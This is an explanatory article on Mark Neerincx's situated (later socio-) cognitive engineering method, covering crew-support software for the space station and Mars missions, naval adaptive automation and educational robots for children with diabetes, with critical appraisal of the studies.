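# Mark Neerincx's situated cognitive engineering method for designing human-agent systems

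## Origins in space and naval work

Situated cognitive engineering (sCE) is a method for designing systems in which people work alongside software agents or robots. Designers who use it start from the demands of the work, what psychologists know about the people who do it, and the technology that is available or expected soon. They derive the system's requirements from these, write down the effect they expect each function to have, and test for it. The method was later renamed socio-cognitive engineering (SCE).

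Mark Neerincx, who developed the method with colleagues, works at Delft University of Technology and at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research. His field is human factors, the study of how people perceive, decide and cope with workload when they operate technical systems. Much of the early work concerned the laboratories of the International Space Station and the control rooms of Dutch warships.

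### Cognitive engineering, and what "situated" added

Cognitive engineering dates from the 1980s. Donald Norman, Jens Rasmussen, and Erik Hollnagel with David Woods wanted to bring cognitive psychology into the design of machines and treat the operator and the machine as one "joint cognitive system" whose performance depends on both. In practice, designers wrote a specification, evaluated it, refined it and repeated the process.

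Neerincx kept the cycle and made two additions, which he describes in *Situated Cognitive Engineering for Crew Support in Space*. The older methods looked at design from the human side. He added the technology side, because adaptive software and its user change each other's behavior. He also asked designers to explicitly turn general theories of cognition into support for a specific setting. The setting matters in space because weightlessness, cramped quarters and odd patterns of light make astronauts lose sleep, and tired astronauts take in less information and need more help.

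In the chapter *Cognitive task load analysis*, Neerincx (2003) argued that no single theory of human cognition covers complex work in every context, and that none would soon. In his view, detailed general models explained too little about the shifting demands on someone solving problems in a naval command centre. He instead proposed a limited "practical theory" that is consistent with accepted facts, such as people's limited processing capacity, and whose predictions are made and tested in a single domain.

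A practical theory may fail outside its domain, and nobody can tell where unless the designers recorded what it depended on. The method therefore emphasises recording this dependence on context. Looking back on the method's history in *Socio-Cognitive Engineering of a Robotic Partner for Child's Diabetes Self-Management*, Neerincx, van Vught and colleagues (2019) explained that the method is called "situated" because an explicit record of context lets later designers reuse a solution and lets researchers generalise from it.

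### Procedures and displays on the space station

Astronauts in a space laboratory run experiments for research institutes around the world. Each institute supplies its own equipment, called the payload, and the procedures for operating and maintaining it. Within a development team, the operations group traditionally wrote the procedures while the software group designed the displays. As a result, astronauts had to follow instructions that did not match the screen, and the interfaces differed from one payload to the next. According to Neerincx, crews on earlier missions had therefore needed long training and preparation, and had performed below their potential. The station was also phasing out paper, so procedures and control panels increasingly appeared on the same laptop.

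Neerincx and his colleagues responded with a process guide that makes both groups work from one analysis. In the analysis phase, the team produces a requirements baseline (the agreed requirements for development) and an operations manual. In the design phase, it refines the baseline into a detailed design document and the manual into the procedures that the crew will use in flight. In the implementation phase, it combines the design and the procedures in the working system. Each phase ends with an assessment, after which the team may go back and change the requirements, the procedures or both. The process comes with thirteen usability guidelines. Five concern what the interface offers, for instance that its functions should map one to one onto the user's goals, and eight concern how it looks and responds.

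The European Space Agency funded a toolkit, SUITE (Situated Usability engineering for Interactive Task Environments), to make this approach available to developers. It consists of an electronic handbook of methods, guidelines and worked examples, and SCOPE (Supporting Crew OPErations), a software framework that combines control panels, alarms, procedures and documentation in a single interface.

SCOPE's most ambitious function is its diagnosis guide. When a payload fails, the software compares sensor readings with a model of the machine to identify faults that could explain them. Where it has no sensor, it prompts the astronaut to take a measurement. It chooses each measurement by weighing the effort required against the new information it would provide, then uses the result to recalculate the possible faults. Once one explanation is probable enough, the software shows it to the astronaut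 with a suitable repair procedure, which can go straight onto the to-do list.

Astronauts are few and busy, so other people did most of the testing. Neerincx argues that this is acceptable if the stand-ins have the relevant task knowledge and the test reproduces the factors that affect performance in the real job. For an early prototype, the team recruited 45 physics and chemistry students, who ran experiments, did maintenance and dealt with anomalies. Building the procedures into the interface and adding navigation support made their work substantially more efficient. Students with navigation support worked faster from the start, but at first they did the tasks less accurately or completely. They improved with practice, while students without the support showed no such learning. Neerincx suspects that they traded accuracy for speed and concludes that users need a minimum of training before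 they rely on such help. The initial drop in performance is a particular concern for crews handling a fault for the first time.

The next test used a real payload, the Cardiopres, which continuously records blood pressure, heart activity and other body signals. Experts reviewed the SCOPE prototype, astronauts walked through it, and ten participants took part in a usability test. Neerincx reports that SCOPE was effective, efficient and easy to learn, and that the astronauts were very satisfied. His lecture slides, *situated Cognitive Engineering* (2009), add that participants in SCOPE's usability tests improved substantially within two hours, and that they judged 38 of 41 usability statements positively and none negatively. Neither account describes a comparison with another interface, so these results do not show that SCOPE is better than an alternative. Neerincx also concludes that SUITE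 cuts the time and cost of development, but gives no figures for either.

The process guide did reach official practice. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization included it in its standard on human factors engineering, ECSS-E-ST-10-11C.

### Mental load aboard ship

The naval work began because the Royal Netherlands Navy wanted smaller crews to supervise more automated ships. This meant merging jobs, and the navy needed to know in advance whether the merged jobs would overwhelm anyone. The usual check was to estimate the share of time a person would be busy and treat anything above 70 or 80 per cent as a concern. Neerincx thought this too crude, and his cognitive task load model adds two factors to time occupied.

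One factor is the complexity of the task, which Neerincx calls the level of information processing and grades with a scheme of Rasmussen's. Skilled routine takes almost no thought, following a known rule takes some, and reasoning through a new problem takes a great deal. Another is the number of switches between tasks, since each switch requires different knowledge and attention to different objects. The three factors form the axes of a cube, and certain regions of it correspond to problems. A person for whom all three are low becomes underloaded after a while. Constant but simple monitoring reduces vigilance, sometimes within ten minutes. Heavy switching with little free time can lead to "cognitive lock-up", in which people stay on their current task although another has become more urgent. If the tasks are also complex, the result is overload.

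Neerincx and his colleagues applied the model on paper to the planned control centre of the Air Defence and Command Frigate. They sketched about 40 scenarios and worked out two, a galley fire in harbour and severe battle damage in wartime. Navy experts estimated the fastest and slowest time for every action and graded its complexity. By these estimates, nobody would have been busy for more than 70 per cent of the time, so the classical measure would not have revealed a problem, but the other factors did. In the fast version of the battle scenario, one manager changed tasks 54 times an hour, and one operator received a new task every 20 seconds for five minutes, nearly always one that required reasoning. A delay by that operator would have held up the whole crew.

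The analysis led to recommendations for allocating tasks and laying out the interface. They had little effect because development of the control system was already under way, and Neerincx concedes that the findings were difficult to incorporate.

Later measurements at sea support the case for more than one factor. The naval engineer Marc Grootjen gives results from three frigates of this class in the TNO slides *System Design & Cognitive Task Load* (2009). The crews worked through scenarios designed to be optimal, typical and extreme.

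| Scenario | Time occupied | Task switches per minute | Average complexity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 48% | 1.57 | 1.62 |
| Typical | 84% | 0.78 | 2.75 |
| Extreme | 79% | 2.14 | 2.93 |

The typical scenario would rank as harder than the extreme one on time alone. The extreme scenario stands out mostly because of the switching. The 84 per cent figure is also well above any in the paper analysis, though the scenarios were different.

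Neerincx and his partners also used the model to decide what kinds of support to build. For a ship's bridge, they designed an information handler that groups alarms, a scheduler that ranks emergencies, a rule provider that shows the procedure for the current emergency, and a diagnosis guide. The last two also appear in SCOPE. In a test with 57 navy cadets, the support raised performance substantially, most of all under high load, and the researchers found no sign that cadets followed wrong advice blindly or lost track of the situation. This is stronger evidence than the ten-person test of SCOPE because the benefit was greatest where the theory predicted. These results do not cover the diagnosis guide, which the project had left out of its first demonstrator because it lacked evidence that the guide worked.

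By 2008 the naval work was published under the method's name. *Situated cognitive engineering* (Neerincx, te Brake and colleagues, 2008) presented adaptive support for handling tracks in naval command centres. A track is the record that a warship's combat management system keeps of a nearby ship or aircraft. The crew has to work out what each ship or aircraft is, whether it is friendly, and whether it poses a threat.

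De Greef and Arciszewski, who also co-wrote that paper, describe the design in more detail in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*. The officer and the software each classify every track, and the system stores both classifications. This allows four levels of automation. At the lowest, the officer can look up the software's classification. At the second, the system flags disagreements. At the third, the software acts on its own classification but alerts the officer, who can intervene. At the highest, the software takes over the task entirely. The system adapts to the officer's load by moving tracks between the officer and the software. The trigger combines signs of slipping performance (slow reactions, a growing number of disagreements) with an estimate of load based on Neerincx's three factors. The estimate uses the total number of tracks as a proxy for time occupied,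 the number of different objects and tasks for switching, and the number of unknown, suspect or hostile tracks for complexity.

De Greef and Arciszewski tested that estimate on 18 students, who handled scenarios with 9, 19 and 34 tracks and rated their workload every 100 seconds. The ratings rose clearly from each scenario to the next. Since all three factors rose together, their separate effects on the ratings cannot be determined from this experiment.

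Four warfare officers and four assistants of the Royal Netherlands Navy tested the full system in a simulated command centre. They performed clearly better with adaptive automation than without it, although they reported no difference in workload or trust. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, a journal article that Neerincx co-wrote, reports an efficiency gain of 60 per cent overall and 65 per cent in the more complicated "asymmetrical" scenarios. These figures also come from eight naval officers, apparently in the same trial. The article reports no negative side effects, but a trial of eight people can rule out only the most common ones.

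In the runs without adaptation, the officers fell further behind in smuggling scenarios, which contained more ambiguous tracks than conventional warfare scenarios, yet they did not rate their workload any higher. De Greef and Arciszewski think the officers kept their effort comfortable by watching a smaller area around the ship and accepting the risk. One officer admitted that his rating should have been at the maximum for much of the time, because he was not getting all the work done. A system that relied on operators to report overload would therefore not have detected it. The finding needs to be replicated, since the two researchers drew their hypotheses from a first look at the same data.

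### The method in outline

Neerincx and Jasper Lindenberg, a colleague at TNO and Delft, named the approach in a 2005 conference paper, *Situated cognitive engineering for complex task environments*, and published a book chapter under the same title in 2008. According to TU Delft's web page *Socio-Cognitive Engineering*, however, the first version of the method came from a project for the European Space Agency on MECA, a crew assistant for missions to Mars. The two accounts are compatible if MECA gave the method its full system for handling requirements, and Neerincx writes that the project extended an existing methodology.

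The developed method has three components. The foundation consists of the operational demands, the human factors knowledge and the technology. The specification describes what the system must do, in which situations, and why. In the evaluation, designers test the specification with reviews, simulations or prototypes, then use the results to revise the foundation and the specification and to develop the next prototype.

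In the specification, a requirement is a statement of what the system shall do. A use case is a structured description of a situation, its actors and the steps in which they use the system's functions. A scenario is a concrete story, often drawn as a storyboard, that illustrates one or more use cases. A claim is a testable prediction of a function's good or bad effect in a use case. The design rationale records the reasons for the design and links its functions to use cases, claims, theory and evidence.

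A designer could describe SCOPE's diagnosis guide in these terms. The requirement might be that the system shall prompt the astronaut for any reading it has no sensor for. The use case would be a payload failure with one astronaut at the laptop, and a scenario would describe a particular astronaut whose blood pressure monitor fails halfway through an experiment. One claim would be that the astronaut finds the fault sooner. A negative claim might be that the extra measurements interrupt more urgent work.

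In *The Mission Execution Crew Assistant*, Neerincx, Lindenberg and colleagues state a rule for linking use cases, requirements and claims. Every use case must refer to at least one requirement and one claim, and every requirement and claim must appear in at least one use case. Designers can therefore spot a requirement that nobody can tie to a situation and an expected benefit, and consider removing it. When a claim fails in a test, they can trace which function it concerned and which theory led them to expect the effect.

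### Two methods with one name

The method's name later changed from "situated cognitive engineering" to "socio-cognitive engineering", reflecting a turn towards teamwork between people and agents and reusable patterns for that teamwork. Neerincx and colleagues explained in 2019 that the method had turned this way because artificial intelligence, robots and conversational agents had begun to change social processes. The method kept its three components.

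Mike Sharples, then at the University of Sussex, and his co-workers had already used the name "socio-cognitive engineering" for their own method. It appears in the title of their paper on training neuroradiologists, *A Socio-Cognitive Engineering Approach to the Development of a Knowledge-based Training System*. They set out the general methodology, which combines software, task, knowledge and organisational engineering, in Sharples, Jeffery and colleagues (2002), *Socio-cognitive engineering*. Sharples (2005), an encyclopedia entry also called *Socio-cognitive engineering*, lists a writer's assistant and a mobile learning device for children among the method's other products.

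The fullest description of how it works comes from a project on mobile learning. In *Towards a task model for mobile learning*, Taylor, Sharples and colleagues (2006) explain that the designers first set general requirements and then run two studies in parallel. In one, they observe how people carry out the activity in its normal setting, and in the other, they work out the underlying cognitive and social processes. They combine the results into a "task model", an account of who does what, with which tools and in what context, before designing new technology. The designers do not rely only on what users say, because people tend to describe how they ought to work, or were told to work, instead of how they do.

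Sharples's method resembles Neerincx's in that both combine theory with the study of practice, use scenarios, and feed test results back into the design. But Sharples's method centres on the task model, a description of human activity that the technology should fit, while Neerincx's centres on the claim, a prediction about what a particular function will do for its users. Sharples's systems are also mostly tools for learning and professional work, whereas Neerincx increasingly designed for software that acts as a member of the team. Neerincx and colleagues cite Sharples when explaining the new name but do not say what, if anything, they took from his method. The technical core of their method was already in place under the old name, so they probably took the name from Sharples more than the procedure.

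## Deriving and testing requirements for a Mars crew assistant

In the Mission Execution Crew Assistant (MECA) project, Neerincx and his colleagues derived a list of requirements from the demands of a mission. TNO led the project for the European Space Agency (ESA), with partners from the Netherlands, Spain and Germany. MECA is intended for astronauts on the surface of Mars. Signals take too long to reach Earth for mission control to talk them through an emergency, so they would have to solve it with the people and software on Mars.

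Every astronaut would have an ePartner, or electronic partner, a software agent that works with them as a team member. Neerincx's lecture slides *Intelligent User Experience Engineering* (2009) list the information it would hold about its astronaut, including personality, experience, normal and current heart rate, location, tasks and how well those tasks are going. From this it would estimate the astronaut's mental load, emotional state, fitness and involvement in the team. If it detected panic, it could reschedule tasks, alert a colleague or change the way it communicates. If the astronaut failed to meet an obligation to the team, the ePartner would try to meet it instead.

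MECA was at a very early stage, and the project's output was a set of requirements. Neerincx stresses that the prototypes were only tools for refining and checking those requirements, not early versions of the final system.

### From three inputs to seven functions

To identify the operational demands, the team read lessons learned from past missions and studies of future ones. They concluded that even highly trained and motivated astronauts can perform worse as their physical and mental capacities decline or emotional and social problems build up. The crew would therefore need support in both routine work and emergencies, including a partner that could take over critical tasks.

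The human factors review covered nine topics, and each led to demands on MECA. Astronauts can have too much or too little to do, so MECA should use the cognitive task load model from the naval work to spread tasks over time and across people. There may be no time to consult Earth about a problem, so MECA should help the crew gather data and test explanations. It should also explain how it works, because the crew would depend on it heavily.

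The technology assessment covered smart environments, sensors that detect a person's condition, and software that acts on its own. It led to the essential assumption that MECA would operate where data and software pass automatically between devices. The team added that MECA must still give support from stored information when this infrastructure fails.

Neerincx and colleagues derived seven core functions from these analyses, the broad kinds of support that MECA must give: health management, diagnosis, prognosis and prediction, collaboration, resource management, planning, and sense-making. They do not show which finding led to which function. Some links are easy to guess, such as the one between the delay in contact with Earth and diagnosis, but a reader cannot check whether another team would have derived the same seven functions from the same analyses.

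The team then wrote six groups of claims, predicting that MECA would make work more effective and efficient, satisfy its users, be easy to learn, improve situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you), earn an appropriate level of trust, and deal suitably with emotional responses in critical situations. Under the method, each core function should have at least one claim. But the published claims concern MECA as a whole, which later made the test results harder to interpret.

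The designers also worked from the bottom up, deriving requirements from concrete scenarios. They wrote a varied set and developed one in detail because it used all seven functions.

In a separate analysis, *Engineering Planetary Exploration Systems*, Baker, Neerincx and Naikar (2008) checked the resulting requirements baseline using work domain analysis. They chose this method, which describes the setting instead of particular events, because nobody can predict every situation. They modelled the Mars surface environment at several levels of detail and abstraction, then compared the model with the baseline. The baseline fully covered the technical side of the mission, but its requirements for daily living needed more work. The team's use of scenarios may explain this gap, since scenarios tend to focus on dramatic events such as a failed heater instead of routines such as meals and washing.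 The comparison can reveal missing requirements, but it cannot establish that the existing ones are right.

### A failed suit heater, from story to requirement

In the detailed scenario, Benny and Brenda are collecting rocks on Mars when the heater in Benny's spacesuit fails. Benny and his ePartner diagnose the fault together, and Brenda checks the suit for ice. MECA predicts that Benny will become hypothermic, calls for help and advises them to start walking. Herman, their colleague in the habitat, works with MECA to choose a rover to collect them, then prepares to receive a patient. Benny faints earlier than predicted, so Brenda has to find a way to get him aboard with the help of MECA and the rover.

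Use case UC078, "Hypothermic astronaut", describes this kind of situation in general terms. It begins with a hypothermic astronaut on a spacewalk and ends with the astronaut being treated in the medical facility. Its actors are the patient, the other astronauts, the rover, the personal ePartner and a MECA unit in the habitat. In the first step, the ePartner detects the hypothermia.

Under the linking rule, every use case must refer to requirements and claims. UC078 refers to at least nine requirements. One of them, RG1015, requires MECA to enhance the crew's ability to perceive their environment, including the condition of equipment and crew, in enough detail to guarantee the crew's safety and the mission's success. RG1015 lists UC078 and two other use cases, so a designer who wants to change it can see which situations the change would affect. The requirement is too abstract to test because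 it does not specify how much detail is enough. Neerincx and colleagues accept abstract requirements at an early stage and expect later rounds to make them more specific.

The claims are attached to steps in the scenario. When Benny and his ePartner diagnose the fault, the designers expect effectiveness, efficiency and ease of learning to improve. When MECA predicts hypothermia and calls for help, they expect better situation awareness and higher satisfaction. Trust should rise when MECA advises the pair to start walking and fall when Benny faints earlier than MECA predicted. Researchers can use these annotations to decide what to measure and when. If situation awareness didn't improve after the warning, they could trace the result through UC078 to RG1015 and ask whether the astronauts had received the wrong information or too little of it.

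All six groups of claims predict benefits, although the method also allows claims about harm. For example, if the ePartner sent a warning as soon as an astronaut's temperature started to fall, the benefit claim would be that help arrives sooner. A downside claim (invented here, not taken from the project) would be that crews break off spacewalks for colleagues who are in no danger. With both claims recorded under UC078, the researchers would count needless returns as well as measure the time to rescue. A later designer who wanted to make the alarm more sensitive would know that needless returns would likely increase. The team might also add a requirement that MECA shall give a confidence level with each warning.

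### What the reviewers changed

Eight ESA experts reviewed the baseline, use cases and scenarios for qualities such as consistency, completeness and verifiability. Each filled in a review table on a website, and the group then met to decide on changes. When the team added a requirement in response to a comment, it recorded the comment's number. Four ESA experts later reviewed the system's design in the same way.

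Four engineers who specialised in human space exploration then spent about three hours going through a storyboard of the scenario. They suggested that MECA should offer alternative solutions and give a confidence level with its advice. They also objected to one of the central ideas, that the system should monitor an astronaut's mental load and emotions, and doubted that this would do any good.

The baseline held 142 requirements after the first review. During the later reviews and tests, the team left 104 of these unchanged, refined 38 and added 25 new ones, bringing the total to 167. The unchanged and refined requirements add up to the original 142, so the team removed none after the first review. Either the first review had already removed the requirements that the linking rule is meant to expose, or it is easier to find a use case for a doubtful requirement than to delete it.

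### A virtual environment against a storyboard

Since nobody could test MECA on Mars, the team had to decide how realistic a substitute needed to be. In *Game-Based Evaluation of Personalized Support for Astronauts in Long Duration Missions*, Smets, Abbing and colleagues compared two ways of presenting the same emergency to 25 paid volunteers with an average age of 23. This version is set on the Moon and reverses the fault, so the cooling in Benny's suit fails and he overheats and faints. Each participant played Brenda and carried out seven tasks with a simplified MECA on a handheld computer.

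Thirteen people used a virtual environment built with a commercial game engine. They knelt on cushions in front of two large screens, wore helmets that blocked their side vision, and heard breathing, a heartbeat and spoken messages through earphones. The other twelve sat at a desk, looked at storyboard drawings and read the same messages as text. In both groups, the experimenter secretly performed the functions that the software still lacked, a technique called "Wizard of Oz".

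During the scenario, participants' average arousal was 5.73 on a nine-point scale in the virtual environment, against 4.41 with the storyboard. In the virtual environment, they also reported more mental effort and scored higher on questions about the order of events and the location of people and objects. They had a stronger sense of being in the space, but the other two components of presence, involvement and experienced realism, did not differ significantly, and neither did the overall presence score.

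The groups differed significantly in speed on only one of the four timed tasks. The virtual environment group was faster at looking up how to treat Benny. Smets and colleagues suggest that these participants saw Benny as a person who needed help and not just as a drawing. This is plausible because only this task directly involved helping him. But one significant difference among four could also be due to chance, and the groups differed in sound, posture and the form of the messages as well as in what they saw.

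Smets and colleagues found none of the expected effects on people's judgements of MECA, with no significant differences in trust, satisfaction or what people had learned through the system. The virtual environment group named more missing functions, and an expert rated their suggestions lower in quality, but neither difference was significant. The purpose of the tests was to improve the requirements. The experiment supports using a virtual environment to study people under pressure, but it gives little reason to think that designers will get better advice from it.

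In more recent work, Archer, Castellano and Cowley tested a spacecraft capsule and a virtual mission with users and found that a narrative scenario improved engagement and understanding of operations. They leave open how best to measure the insight people gain from such immersion.

### Fifteen people test the claims

In October 2007, the team again used a virtual environment to test a newer prototype with fifteen people. Eleven played the roles in a more elaborate scenario, and four submarine operators then took part to check the results. Participants played in pairs, with one in the habitat and the other on a spacewalk. An experimenter again performed most of MECA's functions by following a strict script, so the test could show how people respond to support that works as planned, but not whether software could produce the right diagnosis.

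Eight of the eleven found MECA pleasant to work with, and six thought it offered enough support. Most of those who disagreed wanted a single overview page. The submariners were very positive and saw a need for such a system, but they found the prototype too rigid and warned that it should not restrict the astronauts' work too tightly.

Neerincx and colleagues conclude that the results confirmed the claims in all six groups. Smets (2009) gives a more detailed account in *Evaluation in virtual environments*, which suggests a weaker conclusion. The table lists the designers' reasons for expecting each benefit alongside the comments and problems from the test.

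| Expected benefit | Designers' reason | Comments and problems |
|---|---|---|
| Effective and efficient work | MECA adds to the astronaut's knowledge and mental resources | Participants wanted clearer explanations of MECA's reasoning |
| Satisfaction | MECA acts as a partner and the astronaut stays in control | They wanted a greater feeling of control |
| Easy to learn | The support is part of the task | They wanted the support better integrated into the task |
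| Situation awareness | MECA gives an overview and timely notifications | They wanted predictive displays and support that depends on context |
| Appropriate trust | Astronauts can understand the models they share with MECA | Trust varied as expected, but was hard to measure in one day |
| Suitable handling of emotion | None stated | MECA should adapt its feedback to the urgency of the situation |

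Participants were satisfied but wanted more control, and they found MECA easy to learn but thought its support was poorly integrated. Both predicted benefits may have occurred, but the designers' explanations for them look doubtful. This is a problem for a method that records reasons so that later designers can reuse them. The published accounts also describe no group that did the same tasks without MECA. The claim that MECA "improved" situation awareness is based on participants' experience of the prototype, not on a measured difference.

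Testing also covered the requirements unevenly. Smets notes that some were not in the prototype and that others, mainly technical and interface requirements, drew no feedback. A tested baseline can therefore include untested requirements.

### Testing without astronauts or a mission

European astronauts were too busy training for the space station to take part, so the team used stand-ins. It is unclear whether the young volunteers in the comparison had the task knowledge that Neerincx requires of stand-ins. The submariners come closer, since they spend months in cramped isolation, depend on machines for oxygen and may have no contact with the outside world. But the participants in the October test had no experience of planetary exploration, and a one-day session cannot reproduce the fatigue and social strain that the team gave as reasons for building MECA.

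Even a real astronaut could only guess how a Mars crew will divide its work. *Addressing the envisioned world problem*, a case study on human spaceflight and spacewalks, deals with this difficulty of designing technology for work that does not yet exist. Tests with stand-in crews are better at exposing faults than at establishing benefits. If a submariner finds the dialogue too rigid in a scripted emergency, the designers have good reason to change it, but a volunteer's approval is much weaker evidence of how a crew would feel after a year.

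The engineers, who saw a storyboard, had been reluctant to accept monitoring. Participants in the October test, who experienced a simulated emergency, were very positive about it, although they wanted to be able to switch it off. Neerincx and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because the October group included no real astronauts. But the engineers were not astronauts either, and the change of setting may have mattered as much as the change of people. The team kept the function and planned to investigate the reluctance, which was reasonable as long as nobody treated the favourable result as conclusive.

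### 520 days in isolation

MARS-500 let the team study a crew for much longer. It simulated a complete return trip to Mars in a sealed facility in Moscow. Three Russians, two Europeans and one Chinese participant stayed inside from 3 June 2010 to 4 November 2011 (Sundblad, Zell and colleagues, 2012, *Mars-500*).

The crew used MECA in two groups of three, for half an hour every other week. They flew a simulated lunar lander, played a cooperative game and trained one another in work procedures. According to ESA's *Mars500 gaming helps develop electronic helpers for deep space crews* (2010), the researchers logged results and messages, filmed facial expressions and asked about emotions. They had already tried MECA in a 105-day isolation study and had since added a place for crew members to record and look up their experiences. MECA now collected information on the crew's condition and performance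 and gave them simple feedback on both.

*Improving crew support methods in human-machine teams for long-duration missions* (Smets, Cohen and colleagues, 2012) reports that the crew generally found the functions useful, but that MECA needed "major improvements" in content, personalisation, usability and attractiveness before it could bring large gains in performance and win the crew's acceptance. The abstract in the published proceedings has the weaker phrase "particular improvements". The researchers had restricted the games to control what players did, which reduced the crew's motivation. The lack of a common language also added constraints and costs.

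The study also produced findings that a one-day test could not have produced. According to the proceedings abstract, the two groups differed consistently in how readily they expressed changes in emotion, and memory problems varied between crew members. An ePartner that applied one standard to everyone could therefore mistake a reserved person for a calm one. Each group had only three people, so the study cannot separate the effects of culture from those of personality or group dynamics.

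MARS-500 provided the isolation that earlier tests had lacked, but each crew member used MECA for only half an hour every two weeks, or fewer than 20 hours over the whole mission. The sessions consisted of games and training, so they did not test how MECA would handle an emergency such as UC078.

### Which function caused the effect?

Even a perfectly realistic test of the suit heater scenario would not show which function produced a claimed benefit, because the scenario uses all seven core functions. If Brenda understands the situation better at the end, the diagnosis may have helped, or the prediction, or the shared plan. The designers can use the linking rule to identify which functions could be responsible, but to find out which one was, they need a comparison in which one function changes and everything else stays the same. Testing smaller parts would narrow the possibilities, and Westera,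 Boschloo and colleagues (2010) took up the idea of doing this with individual use cases in *Employing use-cases for piecewise evaluation of requirements and claims*.

Tests of a later version, MECA-HEART, came closer to such a comparison. ESA's *Simulated Mars rover failure puts astronaut ePartners to test* describes four sessions at the agency's technical centre in the Netherlands. During a simulated mission, a wheel jammed on a real robotic vehicle, and the crew had to decide whether to swap the battery, repair the wheel or change the plan. In some sessions the ePartners only gave access to checklists and data. In others they also warned that the mission was in danger, suggested alternatives and could tell people they might be stressed or overworked. One of the four participants was Léopold Eyharts, an astronaut who had flown to Mir and the International Space Station.

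This design separates the effect of active advice from that of simple access to information, which the October 2007 test could not do. ESA described the sessions before the team had presented its results. Any benefit could still be attributed only to the warnings, suggestions and stress cautions together. With four participants, differences between people or practice from one session to the next could also easily hide a benefit or be mistaken for one.

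## Building, testing and revising a robot for children with diabetes

A child with type 1 diabetes has to measure their blood glucose at least four times a day, count the carbohydrates in every meal and snack, and take the right amount of insulin. Parents do much of this while the child is young. At puberty, hormones make glucose harder to regulate, many teenagers resist advice, and control of the disease tends to worsen. In two European projects, Neerincx and his colleagues developed a robot to teach children these skills before puberty.

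### Eleven experiments before a hospital study

The people who tested MECA were given all its functions at once. In ALIZ-E, the first diabetes project, researchers also used sCE, but they tested functions one or two at a time before combining them. They worked with NAO, a small humanoid robot, and iCat, an older robot. *Integrating Robot Support Functions into Varied Activities at Returning Hospital Visits* (Looije, Neerincx and colleagues, 2016) lists eleven experiments and the decision that followed each.

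| What the robot did | Children | Finding | Used in the hospital study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered several activities | 13 | Variety helped motivation | Yes |
| Adapted the difficulty of maths exercises | 20 | Motivation rose | No |
| Made mistakes | 22 | No proven benefit | Yes |
| Paused to "think" before answering | 26 | Children found it more likeable and humanlike | Yes |
| Expressed emotions | 18 | Children recognised them | Yes |
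| Expressed emotions as NAO or as iCat | 14 | Children recognised both equally well | Yes |
| Matched the child's personality | 16 | Ratings of personality disagreed | No |
| Matched its emotions to the child and the situation | 18 | Children showed more, and more positive, emotion | Yes |
| Remembered facts about the child | 30 | Children related to it much better | Yes |
| Talked about itself | 6 | Children talked more readily about themselves | Yes |
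| Invited the child to touch it | 22 | Most children liked to | Yes |

Only two of the experiments, on remembering facts and on the robot talking about itself, involved children with diabetes. Most of the others took place in schools.

The team dropped personality matching because what children said about their own personality did not correlate with what their parents and teachers said. Sixteen children are too few to estimate a correlation well, but even if matching would have helped, a robot cannot adapt to a child's personality without a reliable way to measure it.

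The robot also made mistakes, which were meant to help children feel more competent beside it. The experiment did not show this effect, but the team kept the function because it found the theory convincing. That is defensible, since a test with 22 children can easily miss a real effect. But the function then went into the hospital study alongside others that had passed their tests, and the negative result did not change the design. The team also left out one function that had worked, adapting the difficulty, because each session had few questions and the children varied widely. Test results were clearly only one of its reasons for keeping or dropping a function. The published list at least lets a later designer see which functions are supported by evidence.

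Seventeen children with diabetes, aged 6 to 10, then met the combined robot at a hospital in Amersfoort. Each came for three sessions of about an hour, at least two weeks apart. They played a quiz and a sorting game with the robot, watched short videos, chatted with it and walked it from one activity to the next. An experimenter did the speech recognition and steered the robot's replies. The robot fell over in some early sessions, and most children wanted to help it up. To keep it from hurting them, the team made its motors go slack after a fall.

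The children's average score on the questions that the quiz covered rose clearly, from 11.35 to 13.7. They did not improve significantly on eight questions outside the quiz, so there was no sign of wider learning. Their ratings of fun and closeness to the robot were near the maximum from the first session and could hardly rise. The researchers had expected the children to remember a story better if a familiar robot told it, but they remembered it no better than a story from a robot they had just met. One parent later reported that their daughter was making more decisions about her insulin. The parent thought the robot's mistakes had helped, but the study has no other evidence that they did.

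The hospital study had no comparison group, but the trial in *Design and evaluation of a personal robot playing a self-management education game* (Blanson Henkemans, Bierman and colleagues, 2017) had two. It divided 27 children among a personal robot, a neutral robot and usual care. Both robots played the same quiz, but the personal one used the child's name, gave its eyes the child's favourite colour, commented on progress since the last session and responded to the child's mood. Knowledge rose in the robot groups but not under usual care. The children with the personal robot enjoyed it more, answered more questions correctly and were keener to play a fourth time. The review *Impact of digital health interventions for adolescents with type 1 diabetes mellitus* gives the group sizes as nine, seven and eleven, so a few children could have changed these results. Even so, the comparison between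 two robots is better evidence for a design choice than anything from MECA. It could not settle the question of mistakes, because the researchers describe no difference in error rate between the two versions. The robot got about one answer in five wrong, to match the children's own rate in a pilot.

### From a theory of motivation to rules about data

The second project, PAL (Personal Assistant for a healthy Lifestyle), ran from 2015 to 2019 and was for children aged 7 to 14. They met the robot in hospitals and at diabetes camps, and used an avatar of it at home in a tablet app called MyPAL. Health professionals and parents had their own web dashboards. The method came to be called SCE during this period, and the project's reports use both the earlier and later names.

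The main theory in PAL's foundation was self-determination theory, which ALIZ-E had also used. According to the theory, people are more likely to take up and keep a behaviour if it meets three needs: autonomy (acting willingly), competence (feeling able) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). The designers chose a strategy for each need. To support autonomy, the robot offers choices and gives reasons for an activity. To support competence, it comments on what the child has achieved instead of ranking the child against others. To support relatedness, it treats the child personally and shares small facts about itself.

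To find out what people wanted, the team wrote value stories. Each has the form "as a certain stakeholder, I need a certain requirement to support a certain value in a certain situation". In one, a child needs a robot that listens and talks about itself, to support relatedness at camp, in hospital and at home. Because each story names a value, designers can see where two people's values conflict. For example, parents want to know whether their child is keeping to the treatment, to protect the child's health, but the child may want privacy, such as when staying with a friend.

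PAL deals with this conflict through agreements, which set out who may, must or must not share which information with whom, and under what conditions. By default, the child's information goes to PAL but not to parents or health professionals, though the people involved can agree to change this. As an exception for serious risks, PAL has rules for informing parents and health professionals if the child's glucose is very high or low, or if the child feels bad for a long time.

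The team also asked families what the parents' dashboard should show. *Design, ontology and evaluation of PAL prototype supporting shared child-caregiver responsibility* (Blanson Henkemans, Oleari and colleagues, 2019) describes sessions with 39 children and 45 parents at an Italian summer camp. All the parents wanted to see glucose values and the carbohydrates in each meal. The children accepted this but had little interest in sharing details of meals away from home, and would share their feelings only as an overview, such as an emoticon. The designers therefore kept photographs and diary text off the dashboard.

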